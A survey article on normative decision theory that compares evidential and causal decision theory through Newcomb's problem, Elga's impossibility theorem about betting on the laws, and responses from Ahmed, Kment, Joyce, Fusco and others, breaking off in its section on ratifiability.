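# Adequacy Conditions and Impossibility Results for Decision Theories

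## Decision problems, decision rules and adequacy conditions

Decision theory is the study of rational choice, and its normative branch asks what a chooser ought to do given their beliefs and desires. The orthodox answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is to prefer the option with the greatest expected value, using probabilities based on the chooser's beliefs and values based on their desires. Briggs, in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010), calls this a platitude but points out that the definition of expected value is contentious. Different definitions yield different decision theories, which sometimes give opposite advice.

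Theorists can test a decision theory against particular cases or against general conditions that any acceptable theory ought to meet. Work on general conditions has produced impossibility theorems, each of which shows that no decision theory satisfies all of a small set of conditions that look reasonable individually. Theorists then have to argue about which condition to give up.

### The parts of a decision problem

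An option is one of the acts open to the chooser, and the menu is the full set of options. Options exclude one another and cover everything the chooser can do, so doing nothing counts as an option when it is possible. A state is a way the world may be that the choice cannot causally affect, such as the contents of a sealed envelope or a prediction made yesterday. Exactly one state obtains, and the chooser usually does not know which. An option and a state together determine the outcome.

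Probabilities and values complete the description of a decision problem. Probabilities, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly the chooser believes that each state obtains. Values measure how much the chooser wants each outcome for its own sake. The scale of values has no natural zero or unit, much like a scale of temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a traveller who likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and who is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has value 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has value 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4, but the desires described are the same. Most examples in the literature avoid this issue by using dollars as the unit and assuming that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last.

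The requirement that states be causally independent of the choice blocks a tempting piece of bad reasoning. In an example from Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, a trustworthy extortionist tells a moviegoer that he will smash her windshield unless she pays him $10. A new windshield costs $1,000. Suppose she sets out her problem like this:

| | Windshield intact | Windshield broken |
|---|---|---|
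| Pay | −$10 | −$1,010 |
| Refuse | $0 | −$1,000 |

Refusing is $10 better in each column, so she might conclude that she should refuse whatever happens. That is absurd, because paying protects the windshield. Her choice affects which column comes true, so the columns are not states. She can repair the table by making the columns describe whether the extortionist means his threat. If he does, paying costs her $10 and refusing costs $1,000. If he is bluffing and would leave the car alone either way, paying costs $10 and refusing costs nothing. Now neither option is better in both columns, and paying is the better bet if the probability that he means it exceeds 1%.

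A student makes the same mistake if he argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives this example and describes the philosopher David Lewis's general remedy. Lewis, who gave one of the standard formulations of causal decision theory, took each state to be a complete hypothesis about how the things the chooser cares about depend causally on what the chooser does.

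### Newcomb's problem and the two main rules

The best-known disagreement between decision theories concerns a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes, an opaque one and a transparent one containing $1,000, and may take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor forecast the choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left the box empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The chooser knows all this, and also knows that the predictor is 90% reliable, meaning that the probability of a correct forecast is 0.9 whichever option the chooser takes.

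| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Write v(A, K) for the value of the outcome of option A in state K, and P for the chooser's probabilities. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the chooser to take the option with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × v(A, K)

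The sum runs over the states, and P(K | A) is the probability of state K on the supposition that the chooser takes A. For Newcomb's problem the rule gives:

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So EDT favours one-boxing by a wide margin. With these sums of money, EDT recommends it whenever the predictor's reliability exceeds 50.05%, which is barely better than chance.

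Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the same values but leaves the probabilities of the states unconditional:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × v(A, K)

Let p be the probability that the million is in the opaque box. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p. Taking both boxes has an expected value of $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

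The value of p depends on the chooser's option probabilities, which are their probabilities for taking each option. Someone sure of two-boxing should set p at 0.1, which makes one-boxing worth $100,000 and two-boxing worth $101,000. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to take either option should set p at 0.5, which makes the values $500,000 and $501,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of p, so CDT's ranking never changes in Newcomb's problem. In some other problems, a shift in the option probabilities reverses the ranking, and several conditions in the table below concern such reversals.

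The two formulas differ in how evidence enters them. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and under EDT that evidence counts in favour of the option. Defenders of CDT leave the evidence out because the act does not cause the money to be there. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, makes the causal case by supposing that the chooser plays on behalf of a poor orphan, Oliver, who will get the winnings and can see into the boxes. Whatever Oliver sees, he will beg the chooser to take the option that pays the extra money.

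CDT's answer also depends on the restriction on states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the table can be redrawn with "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as the columns. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither is better in both columns. Applying the causal formula with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 for these columns would give $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, which are EDT's figures. But these columns do not qualify as states, because the chooser's act helps determine whether the prediction is right.

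One-boxers reply that people who take one box get $900,000 on average, while people who take both get $101,000. Two-boxers answer that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people, and that a rational person who meets such a predictor is merely unlucky. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate the two-boxers' point with the rule "take the option that comes first in the alphabet". A predictor who paid only the followers of that rule would make them rich, but that would not show the rule is correct. Yudkowsky and Soares think the comparison fails, because Newcomb's predictor pays for a predicted act, whatever reasoning leads to it, and any chooser is free to perform that act.

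Nozick found that almost everybody thought the answer to Newcomb's problem was obvious, but that people split nearly evenly over which answer was right. Professional philosophers were still split in a 2020 survey, in which 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

### Permissible, required and impermissible options

A decision theory sorts the options in a decision problem into permissible and impermissible ones. An option is permissible if a rational chooser may take it, and required if it is the only permissible option. Under both EDT and CDT, the permissible options are those with the highest expected value, so more than one is permissible when options tie for the highest. In Newcomb's problem, EDT requires one-boxing and CDT requires two-boxing.

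Whether a choice is permissible depends on what the chooser believed at the time, so winning or losing a bet does not settle whether it was permissible to take it.

Some theorists want more from a theory than a list of permissible options. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, assumes that a theory ranks every option on the menu as more, less or equally rational, and counts an option as rational without qualification if nothing ranks above it. Others require less and allow for problems with no permissible option, which philosophers call rational dilemmas. These assumptions matter because a proof that depends on a full ranking does not directly apply to a theory that supplies only a list.

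### Conditions on the pattern of verdicts

An adequacy condition is a general constraint on the pattern of a theory's verdicts. It differs from an intuition about one case, such as the firm opinion many people have about what to do in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a theory makes option B impermissible when the menu is A and B, but permissible when the menu is A, B and C. Either verdict might seem acceptable on its own, but a critic who objects to the combination is appealing to an adequacy condition.

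Adequacy conditions are attractive partly because intuitions about cases conflict, sometimes within a single person. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary world in which smoking harms nobody, but a lesion in the arteries causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, lung cancer. Refraining from smoking would be evidence that one lacks the lesion, but it would not prevent cancer. EDT, in its standard form, favours refraining here and taking one box in Newcomb's problem, while CDT favours smoking and taking two boxes. Someone who intuitively favours both smoking and taking one box agrees with neither theory, and needs a more general ground for deciding what to revise.

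Some adequacy conditions can be checked by looking at a theory's verdict on a single decision problem. Others require comparing its verdicts on different menus, or following a chooser through a sequence of decisions. One condition applies the theory to the choice of which decision theory to adopt.

| What one has to look at | Condition | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| A single choice | Dominance | Never choose an option when another has a better outcome in every state |
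| A single choice | Ratifiability | Choose an option that still has the highest causal expected value on the supposition that you choose it |
| A single choice | No regret | Do not choose what you can already foresee wishing you had not chosen |
| A single choice | Stability | The verdict does not depend on the option probabilities |
| A single choice | Sure-thing principle | If two options are equally rational supposing E is false, rank them as you would supposing E is true (where E is causally independent of the choice) |
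| Different menus | Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | An option that is impermissible on a small menu does not become permissible when the menu grows |
| Choices over time | Dynamic consistency | If a plan is best at the start, the chooser still follows it at each later step |
| Choices over time | Non-exploitability | Do not accept a set of offers that together lose money, for certain or on average, when you could have refused them all |
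| The theory itself | Self-recommendation | The theory selects itself when the choice is which decision theory to adopt |

### What an impossibility result establishes

An impossibility result is a proof that no theory satisfies every condition on some list. Newcomb's problem provides a simple example with four conditions. First, a decision theory must give a verdict on every decision problem that one can coherently describe, including Newcomb's. Second, it must always permit at least one option. Third, it must never permit an option that another option dominates, meaning that the other option is better in every state. Fourth, it must never permit an option whose expected value, conditional on choosing it, is lower than another's. In Newcomb's problem, the third condition rules out taking only one box, and the fourth rules out taking both. Since this leaves no permissible option, which violates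 the second condition, no theory satisfies all four.

The proof takes three lines and does not settle which demand is mistaken. Defenders of CDT drop the demand about conditional expected value, and defenders of EDT drop the one about dominance. A philosopher who believes in rational dilemmas can drop the requirement that something be permissible. Dropping the first demand also has a respectable case behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi held that people cannot assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating about them, and that Newcomb's problem therefore rests on an error. Dropping any of the four demands removes the contradiction, so choosing among them requires a reason from outside the proof, such as an independent argument for the demands that remain.

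Spencer and Wells instead give a counterexample to a particular theory, CDT. A predictor called the Frustrater offers a choice between two opaque boxes, A and B, and an envelope containing $40. The boxes hold $100 between them. If the Frustrater predicted that the chooser would take A, all $100 is in B; if it predicted B, all $100 is in A; if it predicted the envelope, each box holds $50. Since the boxes hold $100 in total in every state, their causal expected values add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more. CDT therefore never permits taking the envelope. Spencer and Wells judge that taking the envelope is required, because anyone who takes a box has probably picked the empty one.

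Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, shows that CDT recommends the gamble only if the chooser is neutral about risk. A defender of CDT can therefore adopt a risk-averse version that recommends the envelope, or hold that risk aversion is irrational and dismiss the intuition. Other philosophers answer counterexamples by building a new theory. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood designed what is now called benchmark theory to stay as close to CDT as possible while giving the intuitive answer in a set of troublesome cases from Andy Egan. An option's score in each state is its gain over a benchmark for that state.

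An impossibility result applies even to theories that nobody has invented yet, so repairing a theory cannot escape it. The history of voting theory shows how such a result differs from a fault in a single method. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet found that majority voting can produce a cycle, with most voters preferring A to B, most preferring B to C, and most preferring C to A. His successors looked for better methods. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow instead listed properties that a method for combining people's rankings ought to have, and proved that no method has them all when there are three or more alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes that Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgments, which a reasonable person might reject. Some readers took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, while others decided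 that at least one of Arrow's conditions is too strong.

An impossibility result is therefore only as convincing as its least plausible condition, so people who prove such results try to assume as little as they can. For example, Gallow's theorem shows that no stable theory satisfies the sure-thing principle, but the proof needs some assumption about inferior options. Defenders of EDT already reject ordinary dominance, so Gallow instead forbids an option only when every other option on the menu is uniformly better, meaning that the worst outcome of each alternative is better than the best outcome of the forbidden option. This condition does not forbid one-boxing, because its best outcome, $1,000,000, exceeds the worst outcome of two-boxing, $1,000. A defender of EDT can accept the assumption, and so cannot avoid the theorem by rejecting it.

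## Dominance, and its conflict with betting on the laws of nature

EDT violates the dominance condition in Newcomb's problem, and defenders of CDT usually count that against EDT. But Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proved that a wide class of theories, including EDT and the best-known versions of CDT, cannot both respect dominance in every case and bet sensibly on the laws of nature.

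### Strict, weak and uniform dominance

One option strictly dominates another if it has a better outcome in every state. It weakly dominates the other if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. It uniformly dominates the other if its worst outcome is better than the other's best. Suppose someone tossed a coin earlier and the chooser has not seen the result:

| | Coin landed heads | Coin landed tails |
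|---|---|---|
| W | $10 | $7 |
| X | $10 | $5 |
| Y | $6 | $4 |

W weakly dominates X, because the two pay the same on heads and W pays more on tails. X strictly dominates Y, but not uniformly, since X might pay $5 and Y might pay $6. W uniformly dominates Y, because even W's worst payment exceeds $6.

CDT never permits a strictly dominated option. It can permit a weakly dominated one, because a chooser who is certain of heads will find W and X equally good. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* therefore adds a condition to the weak principle, that some state in which the dominating option does better must have nonzero probability. Cyclic preferences raise a problem even for strict dominance. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then a lottery that gives A, B and C in three equally likely states strictly dominates one that gives B, C and A in those same states, even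 though each prize is equally likely in both lotteries.

Dominance reasoning fails when the choice affects which state occurs. The moviegoer who faces the extortionist is $10 better off refusing to pay, whether or not the windshield gets broken, but refusing makes a broken windshield more likely.

Uniform dominance avoids this mistake because, when every outcome of one option is better than every outcome of another, shifting probability between states cannot reverse the ranking. Gallow's theorem about the sure-thing principle relies on a condition of this kind.

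### Causal dominance and its rivals

Causal dominance is strict dominance across states that the choice cannot causally affect. Two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing, but EDT recommends one-boxing because the million is far more probable conditional on taking one box. The moviegoer likewise has reason to pay because an intact windshield is more probable conditional on paying, but paying protects the windshield, while taking one box is only evidence that the million is there.

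Defenders of EDT answer that a shift in probability matters whatever its source. They can still use dominance reasoning when the states are probabilistically independent of the options, so that P(K | A) = P(K | B) = P(K) for every state K. Kment shows that EDT implies this restricted principle. CDT implies the corresponding principle for causal independence. The two sides therefore disagree about which kind of independence dominance reasoning requires.

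Causalists can support their version with an argument that Kment traces to Nozick. A chooser who knew what was in the opaque box would take both boxes, whatever it contained. The actual chooser can work this out in advance and, according to the argument, should defer to their better-informed self. Spencer and Wells also recommend two-boxing, but they think causal dominance has counterexamples. They rely instead on a principle that connects rational choice with guidance and with maximising actual value.

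Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, uses another kind of independence. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* describes followers of FDT as considering what would happen if their decision function gave a different output. On this view, dominance reasoning applies only across states that would be the same whatever the output. It therefore doesn't apply across forecasts made by modelling the chooser's decision function, because those would change with the output.

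### Ahmed's bet on the past

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, devised cases in which following causal dominance seems to be a mistake. In the version in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now. She believes that she is free to take either bet and that the past already contained a determining cause of whichever one she will take.

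| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie cannot affect yesterday's state of the world, so CDT treats the truth or falsity of P as a state. If p is the probability of P, Bet 1 has an expected value of 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and Bet 2 has an expected value of p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. CDT therefore prefers Bet 1, whose expected value is $9 higher whatever p is. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Given her beliefs, she can be certain of this before she chooses.

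EDT recommends Bet 2, and Kment agrees with Ahmed that Suzie should take it. The case also weakens the argument from the better-informed self. Bet 1 pays $10 rather than $1 if P is true, and loses $1 rather than $10 if P is false, so Suzie would choose it if she knew whether P was true. But if she deferred to that better-informed self, she would be certain to lose $1.

A defender of CDT might reply that Suzie's bet is a curiosity, or look for a better way to work out what would happen if she chose differently. *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* (McNamara 2024) explains that under deterministic laws, the standard theory of counterfactuals implies that if the chooser had acted differently, either the laws would have been violated or the distant past would have been different. Ahmed had already shown that several theories run into trouble either way, but Elga's theorem covers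 a whole class of theories at once, including ones that nobody has formulated.

### Elga's two cases

In "Betting on the laws", D is the proposition that some particular deterministic laws, such as those of a deterministic version of Newtonian mechanics, hold without exception. The chooser thinks D more likely than not. Raising a hand (A1) endorses D, and keeping it down (A2) denies D. The chooser cares only about endorsing truths and denying falsehoods on this occasion, so being right is worth 1 and being wrong is worth 0. The chooser is certain that the choice has no causal influence on the laws or the distant past. The natural verdict, which Elga calls "Bet", is that such situations are possible and that the chooser ought to endorse D.

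"Newcomb on the past" keeps the options and the chooser's probabilities but changes the values. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that the chooser raises their hand now. The chooser greatly wants H to be true, which is worth M, and slightly prefers to keep the hand down, which is worth T.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
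| A1: raise the hand | M | 0 |
| A2: keep it down | M + T | T |

This is the table for Newcomb's problem when M is a million and T is a thousand. The chooser cannot affect the state of the world in 1900, and keeping the hand down is better by T whether or not H is true. Elga's "Two-box" is the verdict that such situations are possible and that the chooser ought to keep the hand down, whatever positive values M and T have.

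A suppositional theory values each option by its expected value on the supposition that the chooser takes it. P_A stands for the probabilities that result from starting with P and supposing A. Elga requires only that P_A obey the rules of probability and give A probability 1. EDT meets this requirement by using probabilities conditional on A. Versions of CDT meet it by using the probabilities of what would happen if the chooser did A, or by keeping the probabilities of causally independent states unchanged. Each theory must use the same method of supposing in both cases.

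### The proof

Elga's theorem is that no suppositional theory delivers both Bet and Two-box. His algebra reduces to a chain of inequalities:

P_A1(D) ≤ P_A1(H) ≤ P_A2(H) ≤ P_A2(not-D)

- **P_A1(D) ≤ P_A1(H).** Suppose that the chooser raises their hand and that D is true. Because D is deterministic, D and the state of the world in 1900 together settle everything that happens later, including the raised hand. So H is true as well. On the supposition of A1, then, D cannot be more probable than H.
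- **P_A1(H) ≤ P_A2(H).** Raising the hand has an expected value of M × P_A1(H), and keeping it down has an expected value of M × P_A2(H) + T. Two-box requires the latter to be greater, so P_A1(H) − P_A2(H) must be less than T/M. With M at a million and T at a thousand, the difference must be below 0.001. With T at 1, it must be below 0.000001. Since Two-box covers all positive values of M and T, the difference cannot be positive at all.
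- **P_A2(H) ≤ P_A2(not-D).** Suppose that the hand stays down. If H and D were both true, the hand would be up. So if H is true, D is false, and H cannot be more probable than not-D.

Endorsing D earns 1 with probability P_A1(D), and denying it earns 1 with probability P_A2(not-D). Bet therefore requires P_A2(not-D) to be smaller than P_A1(D), but the chain implies that it is at least as large. The proof does not use the assumption that D is probable. That assumption matters only because it makes Bet hard to reject.

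A numerical example shows which steps in the chain different theories reject. Let D have probability 0.9 and H probability 0.5, and let the two be independent. Suppose that if D is false, nothing settles the choice in advance, and the chooser is equally likely to raise the hand or not, whether or not H is true.

| Method of supposing an option | P_A1(D) | P_A1(H) | P_A2(H) | P_A2(not-D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
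| Condition on the option, as EDT does | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Keep the past fixed and let the laws differ | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Keep the laws fixed and let the past differ | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

EDT recommends endorsing D, because 0.90 exceeds 0.10. But it also recommends raising the hand in Newcomb on the past, because H is far more probable given a raised hand. A version of CDT that keeps the past fixed gets Two-box right but recommends denying D, which the chooser is 90% sure of. The figure of 0.45 is the probability that D and H are both true, because only then could the chooser raise the hand without violating D. A version of CDT that keeps the laws fixed instead gives the same verdicts as EDT in both cases.

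Causalists seem to have reason to hold both the past and the laws fixed, since the chooser can affect neither, and *Decision-making under determinism* (Schwarz 2014) sets out the problem in these terms. Elga proves that they cannot hold both fixed when D is more likely than not. On the supposition that the hand stays down, H and D cannot both be true, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. On the supposition that the hand goes up, D cannot be more probable than H. If both propositions keep their original probabilities under both suppositions, then P(H) + P(D) ≤ 1 and P(D) ≤ P(H), so P(D) is at most 1/2.

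### Rejecting one of the verdicts

Someone can reject Bet by claiming that present choices influence the laws. Elga reports that Adam Bales has some sympathy with this idea on a deflationary view of laws, in the tradition of David Hume. The drawback is that, in the example, a person who cares only about the truth and is 90% confident of D would have no duty to say that D is true.

Kment constructs a case that also defeats one proposal for giving up Two-box. The proposal, which Elga builds on work by Cian Dorr and Barry Loewer, keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary with the choice. Its defenders can dismiss odd advice to a person with such eccentric desires about 1900, but the stakes in Kment's case are ordinary money. Suzie's proposition P can be rewritten to concern yesterday's actual state of the world together with whatever laws hold. A theory that keeps the laws fixed then gives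 P the same probability whichever bet it evaluates. The expected values are again 11p − 1 and 11p − 10, and the theory recommends the bet that Suzie is certain to lose.

In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) keep most of CDT but restrict what the chooser takes into account. In their example, Simone is 99% confident of a proposition about the past. Betting on it wins her a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses her $10 if it is false. She knows that if it is true, the past and the laws determine that she will not bet. Standard CDT values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, even though Simone could win the car only by breaking a law of nature.

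Under their theory, selective causal decision theory, she first discards any combination of option and state that would certainly violate the laws. She then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states, separately for each option, and calculates causal expected value as usual. The bet is now worth −$10 and refusing it is worth nothing. The theory also gives the right answer for Suzie, since her only remaining outcomes are losing $1 on Bet 1 and winning $1 on Bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb problem the chooser has nothing to discard, so the theory gives the same answer as CDT.

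Elga's chooser is confident of D without being certain, and Sandgren and Williamson leave open how much confidence is enough to discard an outcome. If certainty is required, their selective causal decision theory agrees with CDT in Elga's cases and gets the bet on the laws wrong. If high confidence is enough, the theory needs a cut-off, and they admit that it is hard to explain why 0.99 should count when 0.9899 does not. For bets on the laws, they supplement the theory with other proposals, one of which uses impossible worlds, where the past and the laws both stay as they are and the chooser still acts differently.

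Kment objects that even with these additions the theory fails in a variant of Suzie's case. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 60% chance of landing tails. Bet 1 now pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Taking Bet 1 means P is false, so it wins only on heads, with probability 0.4. Taking Bet 2 means P is true, so it wins on tails, with probability 0.6. But each bet can be won or lost without violating the laws, so on Kment's reading the chooser has no outcome to discard. Selective causal decision theory then agrees with CDT, which values Bet 1 at 0.6p + 0.4 and Bet 2 at 0.6p.

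Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, grants that Sandgren and Williamson's theory handles Ahmed's counterexamples well, but doubts whether it recommends two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. One of Kment's cases shows how it could recommend one-boxing instead. Suppose the chooser is certain that the past and the laws together guarantee a correct forecast. Finding the million after taking both boxes would then violate the laws, and so would finding nothing after taking one. Once the theory discards those outcomes, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. A causalist who thinks two-boxing is required in every Newcomb problem cannot accept this result.

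### Kment's mixed theory

Kment accepts one-boxing in such cases and builds a theory around it. The chooser should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that the choice does not causally affect, which include the laws and normally the past. The result is a weighted average of the two standard theories. Call an option open if the unaffected facts leave it possible, and settled if those facts determine whether the chooser takes it. The value of A is then:

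P(A is settled | A is open) × (EDT's value for A if it is settled) + P(A is not settled | A is open) × (CDT's value for A if it is not settled)

In the numerical example, endorsing D scores 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, while denying it scores about 0.18. In Newcomb on the past, where M is 1,000,000 and T is 1,000, raising the hand is worth about 909,000 and keeping it down about 92,000. Kment's theory therefore yields Bet here and gives up Two-box. It permits dominance reasoning only when the states have the same probability on the assumption that either option is open.

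However, the theory violates Bet in some cases. Kment describes a room with three blackboards, exactly one of which carries a true message. There is a 60% chance that the true message is "D holds, and the past determines that you will deny it", a 10% chance that it is "D holds, and the past determines that you will assert it", and a 30% chance that it is "D is false, and nothing determines what you will do". The chooser is thus 70% confident of D. To assess asserting D, the chooser sets aside the 60% possibility, which leaves D with a probability of 10/40, or 1/4. To assess denying D, the chooser sets aside the 10% possibility, which leaves not-D with a probability of 30/90, or 1/3. The theory therefore recommends denying D. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it is a counterexample for anyone who accepts Bet without exceptions.

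In Kment's theory, a small change in the chooser's beliefs can also change the values of the options sharply. Suppose that a predictor is 99% reliable and that the chooser thinks it equally likely that the million is there or not. If the chooser is certain that the unaffected facts give one of the two options a chance of 0.9999 but don't settle the choice, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If the chooser becomes certain that those facts do settle the choice, the values become $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the relevant probabilities jump too, since the probability of the million given that one-boxing is open goes from 0.5 to 0.99. This explains how the jump arises within the theory, but it gives little help to someone who doubts that the last ten-thousandth of a chance should matter so much.

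### Joyce's denial that these are real choices

James Joyce, who wrote one of the standard defences of CDT, rejects the use of Ahmed's cases as Newcomb problems. If D is true, he argues, only one option is possible, so the chooser could not have done better. The chooser is then "engaging in an epistemic exercise, not an agential one" (quoted in Sandgren and Williamson). Deliberation should therefore focus on the possibility that D is false. Joyce's view still allows for some choices under determinism. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, can use the states "rain" and "no rain", which do not settle the decision. The difficulty arises only when the value of the outcomes depends on a proposition that settles what the chooser will do.

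Elga's proof that the past and the laws cannot both stay fixed gives this view some support, because it suggests that no suitable set of states exists for both of his cases. But the view leads to strange advice when a great deal depends on determinism. Kment imagines a chooser who is nearly certain that determinism is true. Betting on it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, while betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. If the chooser may consider only the possibility that determinism is false, they should bet against it, because they would then win $1 instead of nothing.

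Sandgren and Williamson add a case in which every state settles the choice but people with different beliefs seem to need different advice:

| | P (settles that the chooser takes A2) | Q (settles that the chooser takes A1) | R (settles that the chooser takes A1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $0 | −$100 | $200 |
| A2 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

Barbara is practically certain of Q, and Ian is practically certain of R. Sandgren and Williamson think that Barbara should take A2 and Ian should take A1. If the case is not a decision, decision theory recommends nothing to either of them.

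### Fusco's appeal to changing probabilities

Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's algebra but questions using a single probability function for both cases. Learning what the prizes are can change how likely choosers think they are to take each option, which then changes the probabilities of the states. Fusco draws on Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which a chooser gradually becomes more confident of taking the options that currently look better than average, recalculates, and repeats this until nothing changes.

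Two problems set in New Jersey illustrate this. In the first, a reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast that the chooser would stay there, and $15 in Secaucus if she forecast a trip there. A chooser who starts out 75% confident of staying values Hoboken at $7.50 and Secaucus at $3.75, and so becomes more confident of staying. In the second, a predictor has paid $20 into the chooser's bank account if the forecast was Hoboken, and there is another $5 in Secaucus either way. Going to Secaucus is $5 better whatever the forecast, so the same chooser becomes confident of going. A chooser can reach both choices from the same starting point, even though no single probability function supports both at the moment of acting. Fusco concludes that Elga's proof likewise does not rule out endorsing D in one case and keeping the hand down in the other.

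If the chooser faced both New Jersey problems at once, the prizes would add up. Staying would pay $30 or nothing, and going would pay $25 or $20. Neither option dominates in this combined problem, so CDT's commitment to two-boxing does not settle what to do.

An important difference between Elga's cases and Betting on the laws is what the prizes depend on. In the problem with $10 and $15, they depend on the forecast, so staying looks better as the chooser grows more confident that they will stay. In Betting on the laws, the prizes depend on D, and in the numerical example the chooser's confidence in D stays at 0.9 whichever option they lean towards. If the chooser's theory keeps the past fixed, denying D therefore always scores 0.1 more than endorsing it. The scores for denying and endorsing are 0.55 and 0.45 when the options are equally likely, 1 and 0.9 when the chooser is practically certain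 to raise the hand, and 0.1 and 0 when they are practically certain not to.

Fusco also assumes that supposing an option leaves the probability of a causally independent state unchanged. H is such a state, so the middle link of Elga's chain holds for every probability function the chooser has while deliberating. Changing probabilities may well explain how one person can rationally make both New Jersey choices. But a causalist who wants to endorse D still needs a different method of supposing or a non-suppositional theory.

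### Theories outside the theorem

The theorem applies only if a theory uses the same method of supposing in both cases, so a theory could avoid it by using different methods in different contexts. It might keep the laws fixed when the chooser bets on the laws, and the past fixed when the chooser cares about the past. Elga thinks this is worth exploring but sees no obvious general rule for picking the method. The difficulty is greatest when a single choice combines the two cases, so that raising the hand both endorses D and gives up T.

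Benchmark theory delivers both Bet and Two-box in another way. It scores an option by how far it is above or below a benchmark in each state, weighted by the probability of that state conditional on the option. Let the benchmark for a state be the average value of the options in it. In Betting on the laws, the correct option is always 0.5 above the benchmark and the incorrect one 0.5 below. With D at 0.9, endorsing scores 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4, and denying scores −0.4. In Newcomb on the past, keeping the hand down is T/2 above the benchmark whether or not H is true, and raising it is T/2 below, so the conditional probabilities of H make no difference. Elga and Kment both note that the theory faces counterexamples in other cases, including one from Robert Bassett.

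## Ratifiability: choices that survive being made

For a causalist, dominance settles Newcomb's problem, but many other problems with predictors have no dominant option. In some of them, CDT's ranking depends on how likely the chooser thinks they are to take each option. Those probabilities shift as the chooser makes up their mind, so an option that looked best at the start can look bad once they have settled on it. Richard Jeffrey responded with a test he called ratifiability in the second edition (1983) of *The Logic of Decision*, the book that contains the standard version of EDT. An option passes if it still looks best on the supposition that the chooser takes it.

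### Jeffrey's test

Let U(B | A) be the causal expected value of option B, calculated with the probabilities that the states have on the supposition that the chooser takes A:

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × v(B, K)

Option A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every option B on the menu. Skyrms (1990) gives this definition in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* and points out that U(A | A) equals V(A), EDT's value for A.

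In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, because its $1,000 advantage does not depend on how probable the million is. Even if we suppose that the chooser takes one box, two-boxing is worth $901,000 and one-boxing $900,000.

Jeffrey had come to think that two-boxing was right, and wanted to reach that answer without using causal notions. Skyrms doubts that the ratifiability test achieves this. To apply it, the chooser must first identify states that the options cannot affect, which takes causal judgement, and someone who has identified those states could simply use CDT.

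A more ambitious hope was that deliberation would bring EDT and CDT into agreement by the moment of action. Skyrms shows that it need not, using a "nice demon" who forecasts the choice and rewards the chooser if the forecast is right:

| | Demon forecast option 1 | Demon forecast option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 2 |

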